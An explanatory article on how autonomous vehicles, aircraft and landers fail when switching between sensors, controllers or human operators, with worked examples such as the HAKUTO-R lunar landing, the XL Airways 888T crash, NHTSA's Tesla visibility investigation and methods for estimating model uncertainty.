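# How AI systems fail when they switch between sensors or between high- and low-confidence operation

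## What a handover consists of and where it can fail

Self-driving cars, aircraft autopilots, spacecraft and mobile robots often change what they rely on during operation. A car may switch from camera to radar when visibility drops, a drone that loses satellite positioning may continue on inertial sensors, and a driving system near its limits may give control to a person. In such a change, called a *handover*, a different sensor, model, controller or person starts to determine what the system does. A handover can fail even when the parts on both sides work, because the new part may take over too late, start from wrong information, or be affected by the same problem as the old one.

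A hypothetical delivery van with nobody on board steers mainly by camera on a clear road, with a forward radar in support. When it drives into fog, the camera image fades over a few seconds, the software stops relying on it, and the van slows down and continues on radar. Then the radar picks up an echo at the edge of the lane that the software cannot classify, and the van sends a request for help to an operator in a control room.

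Camera and radar are two *modalities*, or kinds of sensing, that measure different things. According to *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* (2026), a camera records how much light falls on each pixel, which shows well what an object is, but its distance has to be inferred. Lidar, a third modality, times a laser pulse's round trip and multiplies half that time by the speed of light to get the range, so an echo after one microsecond puts the object 150 m away. Fog scatters the pulse back early. Radar gets distance and speed directly from the frequencies of radio echoes and works well in poor visibility, but its angular resolution is coarse and it picks up echoes that arrive by indirect paths. When radar replaces the camera, the van can still detect that something is ahead and how fast the gap is closing, but it has much less information about what the thing is.

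The fog has caused a *degradation* of the camera, a loss of performance short of complete failure. The *monitor* is the component that judges when the loss has gone too far. Its output moves the van between *confidence regimes*, which are operating states that depend on how far the van can rely on its software's outputs. The van operates normally on the clear road, drives cautiously on radar alone, and asks for help at the unknown echo. The *fallback* is whatever takes over when normal operation cannot continue. It may be a controller, a procedure such as pulling over, or a person.

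### Information, control and responsibility

The van's short trip involves several kinds of change. When the van switches from camera to radar, its source of information changes, but the same software still plans the path and steers. When it enters the cautious regime, the controller may change too. A simpler planner might take over, using the same radar but with a lower speed limit and longer gaps. When the operator answers, a person becomes responsible for something the machine was handling alone a minute earlier.

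How much changes when the operator steps in depends on the kind of help they give. SAE International, the engineering association whose J3016 standard defines much of the vocabulary of automated driving, distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) adopts both definitions. In remote assistance, the operator gives information or advice, for example that the echo is a parked trailer, and the software keeps driving. In remote driving, the operator steers and brakes in real time. Switching to remote driving changes the source of information (now video over a radio link), the controller (now a human) and the responsible person all at once. If the video comes from the fogged camera, the operator is relying on the same sensor that the van's software has just stopped using.

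Responsibility can also transfer formally without anyone acting on it. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, April 2021) defines each party's role by the design of the system, regardless of what the party actually does. A driver who ignores the road while adaptive cruise control holds the speed is still the driver. By that definition, a handover to a person can be complete even if nobody is watching the road.

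### Who must act when automation stops

The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which a system's makers designed it to work, defined by weather, area, time of day and type of road. J3016 calls for a fallback in two cases: when the system leaves this domain, and when a system failure affects the driving. Fog can be hard to assign to either case. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) lists nearly 30 reasons why an automated car might have to stop. It classes local fog banks as a problem inside the domain, but "no reliable information" from the sensors as a limit of the domain. The van could encounter both within the same hundred metres.

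When the trip cannot or should not go on, the vehicle should reach a *minimal risk condition*, which J3016 defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. How it stops depends on the place and the reason. BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, gives the examples of a car with a minor sensor fault on a highway, which moves to the hard shoulder and brakes gently, and a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar, which halts at once. In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The regulations set out when a vehicle must reach a minimal risk condition but leave open how it does so, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, an entry on a site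 that tracks vehicle rules. Under the proposed guidance, the vehicle should come to a full stop with the parking brake on, possibly in the lane, on the shoulder or in the nearest parking spot.

"Minimal" risk means only the lowest risk among the available options, and Kröger and Brettin stress that even the least risky state available to the vehicle may not be safe. In an earlier study, Brettin and colleagues simulated a remotely driven vehicle that lost its connection and braked in a straight line on an urban road with another vehicle behind it. They varied the braking force and the follower's reaction time and concluded that, under their assumptions, this strategy was unsafe.

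The SAE levels, numbered 0 to 5, determine who must bring the vehicle to that condition. Up to Level 2, a person is driving, with varying amounts of assistance, and must already be watching. At Level 3, the system does all the driving within its domain, but a "fallback-ready user" must respond when it issues a *transition demand*, a request to take over. Under an older edition of the standard (SAE International, 2016), a Level 3 system is expected to keep driving for at least several seconds after the request. The user then decides whether a minimal risk condition is necessary. At Levels 4 and 5, the system must perform the fallback itself. The delivery van has nobody on board, so it would have to be at Level 4. The remote operator can help it continue its trip, but the van must be able to stop properly without the operator.

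Level 3 leaves a gap when the user does not respond. J3016 provides for a "failure mitigation strategy" in that case, such as stopping in the lane, but distinguishes this from reaching a minimal risk condition. China's mandatory standard GB 44721:2026, published on 30 July 2026, closes part of this gap by requiring a Level 3 system to carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre if the user fails to take over. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the standard applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027.

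### Detect, decide, transfer, settle

A handover has four steps. First, the monitor detects that the current setup is no longer good enough. Switching logic then determines whether to switch, and to what. Next, the old setup transfers its estimates of the surroundings and the vehicle's motion to the new one. Finally, the new setup brings the vehicle under steady control that it can maintain.

Detection can miss a problem, notice it late, or raise a false alarm. A missed problem can cause harm in modules far downstream of the sensor. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* describes a case where a camera has turned by one degree relative to the lidar, which shifts objects sideways by 1.75 m at 100 m. The software matches a pedestrian in the camera image to the wrong laser points. Because the resulting measurements look consistent, the tracker reports a small uncertainty, the prediction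 module narrows its forecast, and the planner accepts a dangerous gap in traffic. No module after the first has malfunctioned. The case is a thought experiment, but it shows why a monitor cannot just wait for the software to report low confidence.

The monitor also has to estimate the cause. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Potential Sources of Sensor Data Anomalies for Autonomous Vehicles* that engineers who diagnose faults separate detection (whether anything is wrong), isolation (where the fault is) and identification (what kind it is and how bad). They trace strange sensor data to four sources: a fault elsewhere in the vehicle, a healthy sensor that cannot cope with its surroundings, a cyber-attack, and a faulty or badly designed sensor. The same symptom can come from more than one of these. A pale camera image may mean fog or a smeared lens, and the difference matters for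 the van because fog will also impair a lidar, while a smeared lens will not.

False alarms can also create hazards, as when a van stops on a fast road because of a passing cloud of spray. A less sensitive monitor avoids that stop but reacts later to real fog, so designers have to accept more of one error to reduce the other.

Even after a correct detection, the logic may pick a response that is too mild or too drastic, particularly if it has only two settings. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) argues against describing a vehicle after a fault as either operational or not, because different faults call for different remaining abilities. Continuing at reduced performance, for example, demands more of the vehicle than stopping does. The other typical failure is oscillation, or *chattering*. In patchy fog, the van will switch at every patch if it drops the camera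 below some quality score and takes it back above the same score. If a complete switch takes 2.4 seconds and the patches arrive every two seconds, the van never completes a switch and spends the whole fog bank between two arrangements, either of which would have been adequate by itself.

Transfer fails when state goes missing or arrives corrupted. State includes the estimated position and speed, the list of nearby road users and their paths, the manoeuvre in progress, and how uncertain all of this is. If the radar software starts with an empty list, the van loses track of a cyclist the camera was following until the radar detects her. Copying the camera's list avoids that, but may bring in its last estimates from the fog, which are no longer accurate but still carry their stated confidence. Delay also corrupts state. At 30 m/s, a position that is 0.2 seconds old is wrong by 6 m. People taking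 over need state transferred to them too, and that transfer is harder to check. Kröger and Brettin list what a remote operator must understand before acting, including the situation inside and outside the vehicle and whether the cause of the stop has really gone. The operator normally depends on the vehicle for this data.

In the last step, the fallback may not be ready to take over. SAE International stated explicitly in the 2016 edition that the ability to drive does not imply the ability to perform a fallback. Brettin and colleagues describe how a system can run out of fallbacks. An automated car reaches roadworks outside its domain and calls a remote operator, who begins to steer it through. Halfway along, the radio link degrades. The operator can no longer control the car, and the automated system cannot perform a proper minimal risk manoeuvre because it is outside the conditions it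 was built for. The car is in what they call an undefined state, in which it might hit a worker or brake so hard that the vehicle behind runs into it. They propose permitting remote operation only where a dedicated system on the car can reach an adequate minimal risk condition without the link.

A fallback can also fail from the same cause as what it replaces, as when the operator has to look through the fogged camera. This is called a *common-cause failure*. Separate hardware removes some common causes. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* describes designs that keep the monitor and the stopping controller on their own microcontroller, so they keep running if the main processor stalls. Weather remains a common cause because every sensor on the vehicle is exposed to it.

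The vehicle may also have no safe way to resume driving. Suppose the van has stopped on the shoulder and the fog around it clears, though there may be another bank 300 m down the road. EU rules allow a fully automated vehicle to leave a minimal risk condition only after its self-checks or an operator confirm that the cause is gone, and the standard ISO 23793-1 always requires human involvement before operation resumes. Beyond that, Kröger and Brettin found no detailed specification for resuming operation in the European, German, Swiss or American rules they examined, and nothing on what to do with a vehicle that must be removed from the road because its fault persists. Their paper is based on reading the rules and building scenarios, so it shows that the gap exists but not how often it causes problems.

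### The time budget

All four steps take time, and the vehicle keeps moving meanwhile. If they follow one another, a handover can succeed only if

detection + decision + transfer + settling < time to the hazard

where the time to the hazard, for a stationary obstacle, is the distance at which the sensors can first pick it up divided by the vehicle's speed. Take a car at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and some purely illustrative step times: 0.6 seconds to detect, 0.4 to decide, 0.2 to transfer and 1.2 to settle, 2.4 seconds in all. With 150 m of clear view the car has 5 seconds, and the handover finishes with 2.6 to spare. In fog that cuts the view to 60 m it has 2 seconds. The handover would be complete 0.4 seconds after the collision.

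Even the comfortable case leaves little margin, because the new controller still has to respond to the obstacle. If the car holds its speed during the handover and then brakes firmly at 6 m/s², its stopping distance from speed *v* at deceleration *a* is *v*²/2*a*, here 75 m. The handover has already used 72 m, so the car needs 147 m of the 150 m available. Braking therefore takes up nearly all the distance the car would cover in the spare 2.6 seconds. In the fog, the braking distance alone is longer than the distance the car can see, so even an instant handover would not let it stop in time. With the same step times, it would have to be travelling at about 16 m/s when the obstacle came into view.

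In practice, the steps can overlap. Keeping a radar tracker running even when it isn't needed shortens both transfer and settling. But the time budget has to cover slow handovers as well as average ones, and fog tends to produce slow ones. It thickens gradually, so the monitor has no sharp change to detect, and visibility falls while the monitor is still gathering evidence.

The more reliable way to gain time is to slow down before the switch becomes urgent. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* points to monitoring methods that recognise an approaching limit of the operational design domain and reduce the vehicle's functions before normal performance becomes unsafe. In this fog, the same 60 m of view gives the car 4 seconds at 15 m/s instead of the 2 it has at 30 m/s. Slowing early matters even more in a Level 3 car, because a transition demand adds several seconds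 for the driver to respond.

The same calculation applies to drivers behind the van. If the van's fallback is to stop in its lane, a driver who approaches at 30 m/s and can see only 60 m ahead will hit the stopped van even if they brake as soon as they see it, because stopping at 6 m/s² takes 75 m.

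## Detecting that a sensor can no longer be trusted

The delivery van's monitor has no access to the true scene, so it can only check the camera's output against an expectation. That expectation can come from a message schedule, the usual look of an image, another sensor's reading, or the van's own running estimate of where things are. Each of these checks misses some faults, and each can reject a healthy sensor if the expectation is wrong.

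### Timeouts, blockage and image quality

The simplest check is a *message timeout*, which needs only a clock. A camera that takes 30 images a second should deliver one every 33 milliseconds. If the monitor declares the camera lost after three missing images, detection takes about 0.1 seconds, during which a car at 30 m/s travels 3 m. A timeout detects a cut cable or a crashed camera program, but not a camera that keeps sending the same frozen image on schedule. To detect that, designers can add a counter that must advance with each new image.

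Fog does not delay messages, so the monitor also has to examine the image itself. It can measure contrast, sharpness or the share of pixels that glare has turned fully white. For a radar, it can count the echoes and measure their strength. Zhao and colleagues call checks of this kind signal-based, because they compare features of the raw signal with those of a healthy system. Such checks need no complete model of the system, but unknown disturbances at its input can mislead them. For a camera, the input is the scene, which nobody controls. A snow-covered field has little contrast even through a clean lens, and an empty road returns few echoes to a healthy radar. (A perception model also reports confidence in its own output, but that number needs checking too.)

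Blockages are rare, which makes false alarms a bigger problem than a check's error rate suggests. Suppose something covers a camera's lens in 1 of every 1,000 checks, and the check catches 95% of these cases but also raises an alarm for 1% of clean lenses. In 100,000 checks, it produces 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in eleven is correct. If the monitor waits for three alarms in a row and the errors are independent, false alarms almost disappear and it still catches 86% of blockages. But detection takes three times as long, and the errors are rarely independent, since low sun that spoils one image will usually spoil the next.

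### Covered radars on production cars

In *Safety Implications of Potential Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Sensor Degradation*, Stowe, Alcazar and colleagues (2025) at Virginia Tech tested how production cars perform with a partly blocked sensor. They did the study for the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). To simulate road grime or a bad bumper repair, they fixed panels in front of the forward radar on each of three cars. The panels carried epoxy, steel-reinforced epoxy, blacktop, spruce needles, or body filler with mesh, each at three levels of severity. The cars then drove at 25 mph (40 km/h) towards a stationary dummy car, with their cameras uncovered.

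On Vehicle 1, forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking both failed in 6 of the 14 degraded conditions the team tested. Steel-reinforced epoxy disabled them even at the lowest level, while plain epoxy had no effect at any level. In each condition, the car either warned and braked or did neither. Vehicles 2 and 3 warned and braked in every condition. Adaptive cruise control, which the team tested behind a moving car, kept working on all three vehicles.

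The team then fitted Vehicle 1 with the heaviest steel-reinforced panel and repeated the braking test to see whether the car would report a fault. After about three runs, which took roughly 15 minutes, the car displayed a message and switched off its radar functions. The functions returned once the team had removed the panel and restarted the car. Vehicle 3 also displayed fault messages, although its emergency braking still worked. Vehicle 2 displayed none throughout the tests and braked correctly every time. The lack of messages may mean that the camera made up for the radar or that the car's monitor missed the degradation, but the test cannot show which.

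A delay of 15 minutes could be acceptable for grime that builds up over months, but not when a slab of slush hits the bumper on a motorway. Several manufacturers told the researchers that they disable an assistance system when a health check finds degraded performance, since the driver remains responsible. This matches what happened in Vehicle 1 after the message appeared, but until then the driver would have had no emergency braking and no way of knowing it.

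Tests of the separate sensors help explain why it is hard to detect that a radar is covered. The coverings changed the strength of the echoes more than the measured positions. In some runs the readings even became less scattered, probably because the covering filtered out weak echoes. A monitor that checked for displaced or noisy readings would have found little wrong with such a radar, although the radar might have been missing objects altogether.

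A missing detection also doesn't necessarily mean that the camera is blocked. In separate tests of lane-keeping functions, Vehicle 1 failed to detect the dashed yellow line on its left about 60% of the time with nothing covering the camera. If its monitor treated every missing line as a sign of a dirty camera, it would continually raise false alarms.

The report covers only three cars, with few runs and a single speed in the braking tests, so it cannot show how common any of these behaviours is. It also states that readers should not use it to judge the safety of particular models. It does show that a production car can lose emergency braking well before it alerts the driver.

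### Tesla's degradation detection

A monitor has much less time to detect fog, glare or dust than grime. These conditions are also harder to judge in a car that sees the road only with cameras, because it has no other type of sensor to check the cameras against. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, relies on cameras alone. It steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must stay attentive and ready to take over.

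Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021 and sent its cars a *degradation detection system* as a software update. According to a Reuters report carried by Carrier Management, the system is meant to recognise when the cameras cannot reliably perceive the road and warn the driver to take control. NHTSA opened an investigation of it, PE24031, in October 2024 after four crashes in reduced visibility. When the agency closed that phase in March 2026, it had identified nine incidents, one of them fatal (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

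On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, partly because of doubts about Tesla's repair. Tesla had started work on an improved detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. NHTSA is concerned that both the original and the updated system fail to detect poor visibility or to warn properly, and it is examining six more recent incidents.

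Tesla's position is known mainly from NHTSA's documents, and the company did not immediately respond to Reuters when the investigation was upgraded. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine incidents if the cars had had it at the time. In April 2025, Tesla also told investors that a new "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the degradation that glare causes in its cameras. Even if both claims are right, glare is only one of the conditions at issue, and Tesla does not claim that the update would have changed the other six incidents.

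The next step in NHTSA's investigation is to measure the delays. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July 2026, NHTSA asks Tesla how much time passes between an obstruction coming into view and the system recognising it, between recognition and the alert, and between the alert and the system disengaging. These intervals take up the early part of the time available for a handover. NHTSA also asks which conditions the system cannot recognise at all, and notes that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD was impaired or that they had to intervene. According to Electrek (2026), it also asks about a 2024 change that turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Even if a monitor detects fog in time, it can still fail if the driver does not notice the alert.

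The nine incidents don't measure how often the detection works, because NHTSA collected only crashes. A drive in which the system recognised the fog and the driver took over would not be among them. NHTSA may also not know of every crash, because Tesla said gaps in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying them uniformly. The case is still open as far as public reports show. In August, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to complete eight of its answers, including the one on when alerts occurred in each crash. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), published after a crash on 13 October, described the investigation as under way and mentioned no finding of a defect.

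### The residual test

Even with a single sensor, a vehicle can check new readings against earlier ones. Its software keeps a running estimate of position and motion, uses it to predict the sensor's next reading, and subtracts the prediction from the actual reading. The difference is called the *residual*. Zhao and colleagues class this approach as model-based. It needs little data while running but requires an explicit model of how the system behaves.

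Whether a residual is too large depends on how much error to expect. The usual *residual test* computes

d² = νᵀS⁻¹ν

and rejects the reading if d² exceeds a threshold. Here ν (the Greek letter nu) is the residual, written as a column of *m* numbers if the sensor reports *m* quantities, and νᵀ is the same column turned into a row. S is the covariance matrix of the residual. Its diagonal holds the variance of each quantity, which is the square of its standard deviation, and the other entries describe how the errors vary together. S⁻¹ is the inverse of that matrix. In a Kalman filter, the standard method for keeping such estimates, S = HPHᵀ + R. P is the covariance of the predicted state, H converts a state into the reading it should produce, and R is the covariance of the sensor's noise. S therefore combines the uncertainty of the estimate with that of the sensor.

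The result, d², is the squared distance between reading and prediction, measured in units of expected error. Suppose the van's radar tracks a car with an expected error of 0.5 m in distance and 3 m sideways, and the two errors are unrelated. A reading that is off by 3 m in distance gives d² = (3/0.5)² = 36, while one that is off by 3 m sideways gives d² = (3/3)² = 1.

If the errors follow a normal distribution and S is correct, d² follows a chi-squared distribution with *m* degrees of freedom. The designer chooses what share of good readings should pass the test and looks up the threshold. For 99.73%, the threshold is 9 when *m* = 1 (a limit of three standard deviations) and 11.83 when *m* = 2. The sideways error above passes the test, and the error in distance fails.

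With one quantity, the formula reduces to the residual squared, divided by its variance. Take an imaginary lunar lander whose software estimates its altitude at 2,000 m, with an assumed standard deviation of 100 m for the residual. The lander crosses the rim of a crater, the ground drops away, and its rangefinder correctly reports 5,000 m. Then

d² = (5,000 − 2,000)² / 100² = 900

which is a hundred times the threshold, so the software rejects the reading. Since it has rejected the reading, it does not correct the estimate. A second later the lander has descended another 30 m. The estimate is 1,970 m, the rangefinder correctly reports 4,970 m, and d² is again 900. Every further reading fails in the same way, because the test keeps comparing a working sensor with an estimate that only the sensor could have corrected.

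A large d² means that the reading, the estimate or the assumed uncertainty must be wrong, but the formula can't show which. A broken rangefinder that reported 5,000 m over flat ground would give the same 900. Always rejecting the reading means assuming, without checking, that the reading is at fault.

### HAKUTO-R Mission 1

This happened on 26 April 2023, Japanese time, when the Japanese company ispace tried to land its uncrewed HAKUTO-R Mission 1 spacecraft on the Moon. According to ispace's *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023), the lander's measured altitude rose sharply as it flew over a cliff about 3 km high at the rim of a crater. The measured and estimated altitudes then differed by more than the allowed limit, so the software attributed the gap to a faulty sensor and ignored altitude measurements from then on.

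The rest of the descent went almost perfectly. The lander had slowed to less than 1 m/s and was upright when its estimated altitude reached zero, but it was still about 5 km above the surface. According to SpaceNews's report on the company's briefing, the lander kept descending at about 1 m/s until it ran out of propellant, then fell and hit the surface at more than 100 m/s. Reaching the surface at 1 m/s would have taken more than 80 minutes of powered descent.

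The sensor was a laser rangefinder, and it was working. The estimate came from an inertial measurement unit, which senses the vehicle's motion and cannot detect that the ground below has dropped. The measured and estimated altitudes had matched until the vehicle passed the rim. The final error of 5 km is larger than the 3 km step, and ispace's statement does not explain the difference. The inertial estimate may have continued to drift once it had no altitude measurements to correct it.

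ispace had included the filter on purpose. Ryo Ujiie, its chief technology officer, said at the briefing that the aim was to make the control system more robust against a failure of the sensor hardware. That is a reasonable aim, since a rangefinder that really fails during a landing can also destroy the lander. The company has described the filter only as one that rejects measurements far from the estimate, so its exact formula may differ from the one above.

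The filter's assumption had been more reasonable for the original landing site, Lacus Somniorum, a plain with few craters. After the critical design review of February 2021, ispace moved the site to Atlas Crater to increase the benefit to itself and its customers. It ran many landing simulations before the flight, but found afterwards that they had not adequately represented the terrain along the new route. The US company Draper supplied the software, but ispace accepted the blame because it had set the requirements.

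A better description of the terrain could have helped the imaginary lander. Suppose its designers had expected the ground near the rim to vary with a standard deviation of 1,000 m. Adding that variance gives S = 100² + 1,000², which lowers d² from 900 to 8.9, so the reading just passes. Including a terrain map in the prediction would work even better, because the software would then account for the jump.

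### Letting a rejected sensor back in

A simple remedy is to limit how long the software can keep rejecting a sensor's readings. With the threshold at 9, the test rejects about one good reading in 370 by chance. If the rangefinder reports ten times a second and the errors are independent, three chance rejections in a row will occur about once in two months. A second or two of continuous rejections therefore almost certainly means that something is wrong, though it doesn't identify the fault. A designer might let the software reject readings for five seconds and then reset the estimate to match the sensor.

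The drawback is that after five seconds the software will also trust a rangefinder that has failed. The software can reduce this risk by requiring the rejected readings to change in line with the vehicle's motion. For a lander descending at 30 m/s, they should fall by 30 m each second. This check catches a sensor stuck at 5,000 m, but not one with a constant offset of 3,000 m that otherwise works normally.

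Another remedy is to let the assumed uncertainty grow while the estimate receives no corrections. A Kalman filter already does this, at a rate that depends on the errors its designers allowed for. If the imaginary lander's software allows for an error of 1 m/s in vertical speed, the standard deviation of the residual takes about 17 minutes to grow from 100 m to 1,000 m, the point at which the software accepts the reading. If it allows for 10 m/s, this takes 100 seconds, but even that may be too long for a landing.

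The wider limit also weakens the software's protection against bad readings. At a standard deviation of 1,000 m, any reading within 3,000 m of the estimate passes, including one from a broken sensor. Because the filter now gives its own estimate almost no weight, the first accepted reading can move the estimate by nearly 3,000 m in a single step, which may cause a controller to make a violent manoeuvre.

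Neither remedy catches a slow drift. Suppose the rangefinder's error grows by 1 m every second, it reports ten times a second, and each accepted reading moves the estimate 64% of the way towards it. The estimate follows the sensor and is wrong by 600 m after ten minutes. The drift never adds more than about 0.16 m to a residual, far less than the assumed deviation of 100 m, so the test passes nearly every reading.

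To find out which side is wrong, the software needs another source of information. For a lander, this could be a radar altimeter or a camera that matches craters to a map. Sometimes a physical rule is enough, such as the fact that a lander at zero altitude cannot go on sinking for a minute. An extra sensor adds weight, power consumption and cost, and is one more component that can fail. It also has to measure the same thing accurately enough to be useful. If the van's radar puts a car at 80 m with an expected error of 1 m, and its camera puts it at 90 m with an expected error of 5 m, the variance of the difference is 1² + 5² = 26. That gives d² = 100/26, or about 3.8, which is below the threshold of 9. The camera's distance estimate is too imprecise for a 10 m gap to show that either sensor is wrong.

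### Majority voting and XL Airways Germany 888T

A disagreement between two sensors shows that at least one is faulty, but not which one. With three sensors of the same kind, the software can take a vote, for example by discarding any reading that lies far from the other two or by always using the middle value. If the sensors report angles of 4.0, 4.1 and 12 degrees, both rules ignore the 12. This works as long as only one sensor fails. If two are wrong and agree, the vote discards the correct reading.

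An Airbus A320 crashed into the Mediterranean near Perpignan on 27 November 2008 after such a vote, killing all seven people on board. XL Airways Germany was operating flight 888T to check the aircraft before returning it to its owner, Air New Zealand, at the end of a lease. The A320 has three vanes that measure the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. An aircraft stalls when this angle becomes too large, so the flight control computers use the vanes' readings to stop the pilots from flying too slowly.

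The BEA, France's accident investigation bureau, found that workers had rinsed the aircraft three days before the flight without the required covers on the vanes. Water got into two of the three sensors and froze during the flight, so both vanes stuck at nearly the same angle. The computers compared the three values and, because those two agreed, rejected the third vane, which was still working.

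The crew did not know this. During the approach, at low altitude, they slowed the aircraft to demonstrate its low-speed protection. As the true angle of attack rose, the two frozen vanes stayed at the moderate angle of cruising flight, so the protection never activated. The aircraft stalled, and the crew did not regain control before it hit the sea. The vote was only part of the cause, and the BEA also criticised the crew for improvising the demonstration at low altitude and for not breaking it off when the speed reached the limits in their check programme.

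The rinse water made both vanes freeze in steady cruise, when they showed the same correct angle. Once the true angle changed, both readings were wrong but still matched. Two vanes that had broken for unrelated reasons would rarely have given matching readings.

Comparing the frozen vanes with other measurements could have exposed the fault, but only once the aircraft slowed down. In level flight, lift must equal weight, and at a given angle of attack, lift is proportional to the square of the speed. An aircraft that loses 20% of its speed therefore needs a 56% higher lift coefficient, which requires a larger angle of attack if the flaps are unchanged. A vane that does not move during such a deceleration must be stuck. In cruise, a healthy vane hardly moves either, so this check would not have detected the problem there.

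## Estimating when a model's output is unreliable

Software can misinterpret a camera's images even when the camera passes every check described so far. Suppose the delivery van approaches a lorry lying on its side. The image is sharp and arrives on time, but the network that detects vehicles was trained only on upright ones and classifies the lorry's roof as empty road. Distance estimates can also be wrong. According to *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving*, recent networks that estimate distance from camera images rival lidar and radar in normal conditions, but can output confident and geometrically wrong distances in unfamiliar scenes. A model can also make mistakes when the camera records correctly. LED traffic lights flicker too fast for people to notice, so a camera with a short exposure can capture a lit signal at a moment when it is dark, and the model can treat the signal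 as off.

Uncertainty about a model's output has two sources. One is noise in the data, which causes *aleatoric* uncertainty. If a distant figure covers only twenty pixels, a model may be unable to tell whether it is a cyclist or a pedestrian, however much it has learned. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, links this kind of uncertainty mainly to the sensors' measurement noise, limited range and low resolution. The other source is the model's lack of knowledge, which causes *epistemic* uncertainty. More training data can reduce it.

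Noise and unfamiliar inputs need different remedies. A second sensor or a shorter distance helps against noise, but a sharper picture of the overturned lorry would not help a network that has never learned to recognise one. That case needs a different model or a person. Fog can cause both problems, since it adds noise for every model and is unfamiliar to one trained only in clear weather.

### Softmax confidence and temperature scaling

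The cheapest estimate of reliability is the confidence that a classifier already outputs. The network computes a raw score *z* for each class, and the *softmax* function turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here pₖ is the probability for class *k*, the sum runs over all classes, and T, the *temperature*, is normally 1. Scores of 4 for "car", 2 for "van" and 1 for "sign" give probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%. The largest value, 84%, is the model's confidence.

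That number is useful only if the model is right in about 84% of the cases in which it reports 84%. This agreement is called *calibration*, and the usual measure of how far a model falls short of it is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). To compute it, an engineer sorts N predictions into groups B₁ to B_S by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σₛ (|Bₛ| / N) × |accuracy(Bₛ) − confidence(Bₛ)|

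Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions. For 600 of them, its average confidence is 95% and its accuracy is 90%. For the other 400, its average confidence is 70% and its accuracy is 60%. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07. But a low ECE doesn't make a model useful. If 95% of images show a clear road, a model that always answers "clear" with 95% confidence has an ECE of zero and never detects an obstacle.

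*Temperature scaling* corrects overconfidence after training. The engineer takes labelled examples that the model did not train on and finds the T that makes its probabilities fit the labels best. With T = 2, the scores above give 63%, 23% and 14%. The method adds almost no computation while the system runs. However, it leaves the order of the classes unchanged, so it can't correct a wrong answer. It also applies the same T in every condition, so the van will still use a temperature fitted on clear days when it enters fog.

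Even after scaling, softmax divides 100% of the probability among the classes the model knows, whether or not any of them is right. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and then showed them letters. Most of the methods they tested gave highly confident answers.

### Ensembles

An *ensemble* is a group of networks trained separately on the same task from different random starting values. At run time, every network processes the same image, and the software averages their probabilities. The spread of those probabilities adds information that a single network can't provide. If four networks each give a 50% probability that a figure is a cyclist, the image itself is probably ambiguous. If two give 95% and two give 5%, the average is still 50%, but the training data evidently wasn't enough to determine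 how to classify such an image.

Ovadia and colleagues tested how well these methods work when the data change. They distorted photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, in 16 ways, including blur, noise and fog, each at five strengths. The median ECE was 0.102 for plain softmax confidence, 0.072 with temperature scaling and 0.032 for an ensemble of ten networks. In the worst quarter of the distortions, the ECE was at least 0.164, 0.129 and 0.053 respectively. Doubling the networks' width did not improve calibration under strong distortion, so the ensemble's advantage did not come from size alone.

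Every method's uncertainty estimates got worse as the distortions grew, and good calibration on ordinary test data usually didn't carry over to distorted data. On online advertising data with some of the inputs scrambled, temperature scaling raised the median expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.097 to 0.113, while the ensemble's was 0.100. The data were static, the distortions were artificial and the networks are now old, so the numbers do not transfer to a car. The results still matter for handovers because they indicate that a calibration test in normal conditions is a poor guide to how confidence will behave in abnormal ones.

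An ensemble of ten networks needs ten times the computation and memory of one, although Ovadia and colleagues got most of the benefit from five. Even with five, a vehicle's computer that receives 30 images a second has to run a network 150 times a second. Ensembles typically fail as the two frozen vanes on the A320 did, by agreeing on a wrong answer. The networks all learned from the same data, so if it included no overturned lorries, they may all make the same mistake when they see one.

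### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

A detector can also check whether the current input resembles the training data. An engineer runs the training images through the network and records its internal *features*, the long list of numbers it computes before giving an answer. At run time, the detector measures how far the features of a new image lie from the recorded ones. It can use the same squared distance as the residual test, with the average features as the prediction. It raises an alarm when the distance passes a limit that few training images exceed. This method takes little extra computation and requires no examples of failures. Shah, Ambrus and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, built a detector for robot arms without any failure data and reported that it found failures faster and more accurately than earlier methods.

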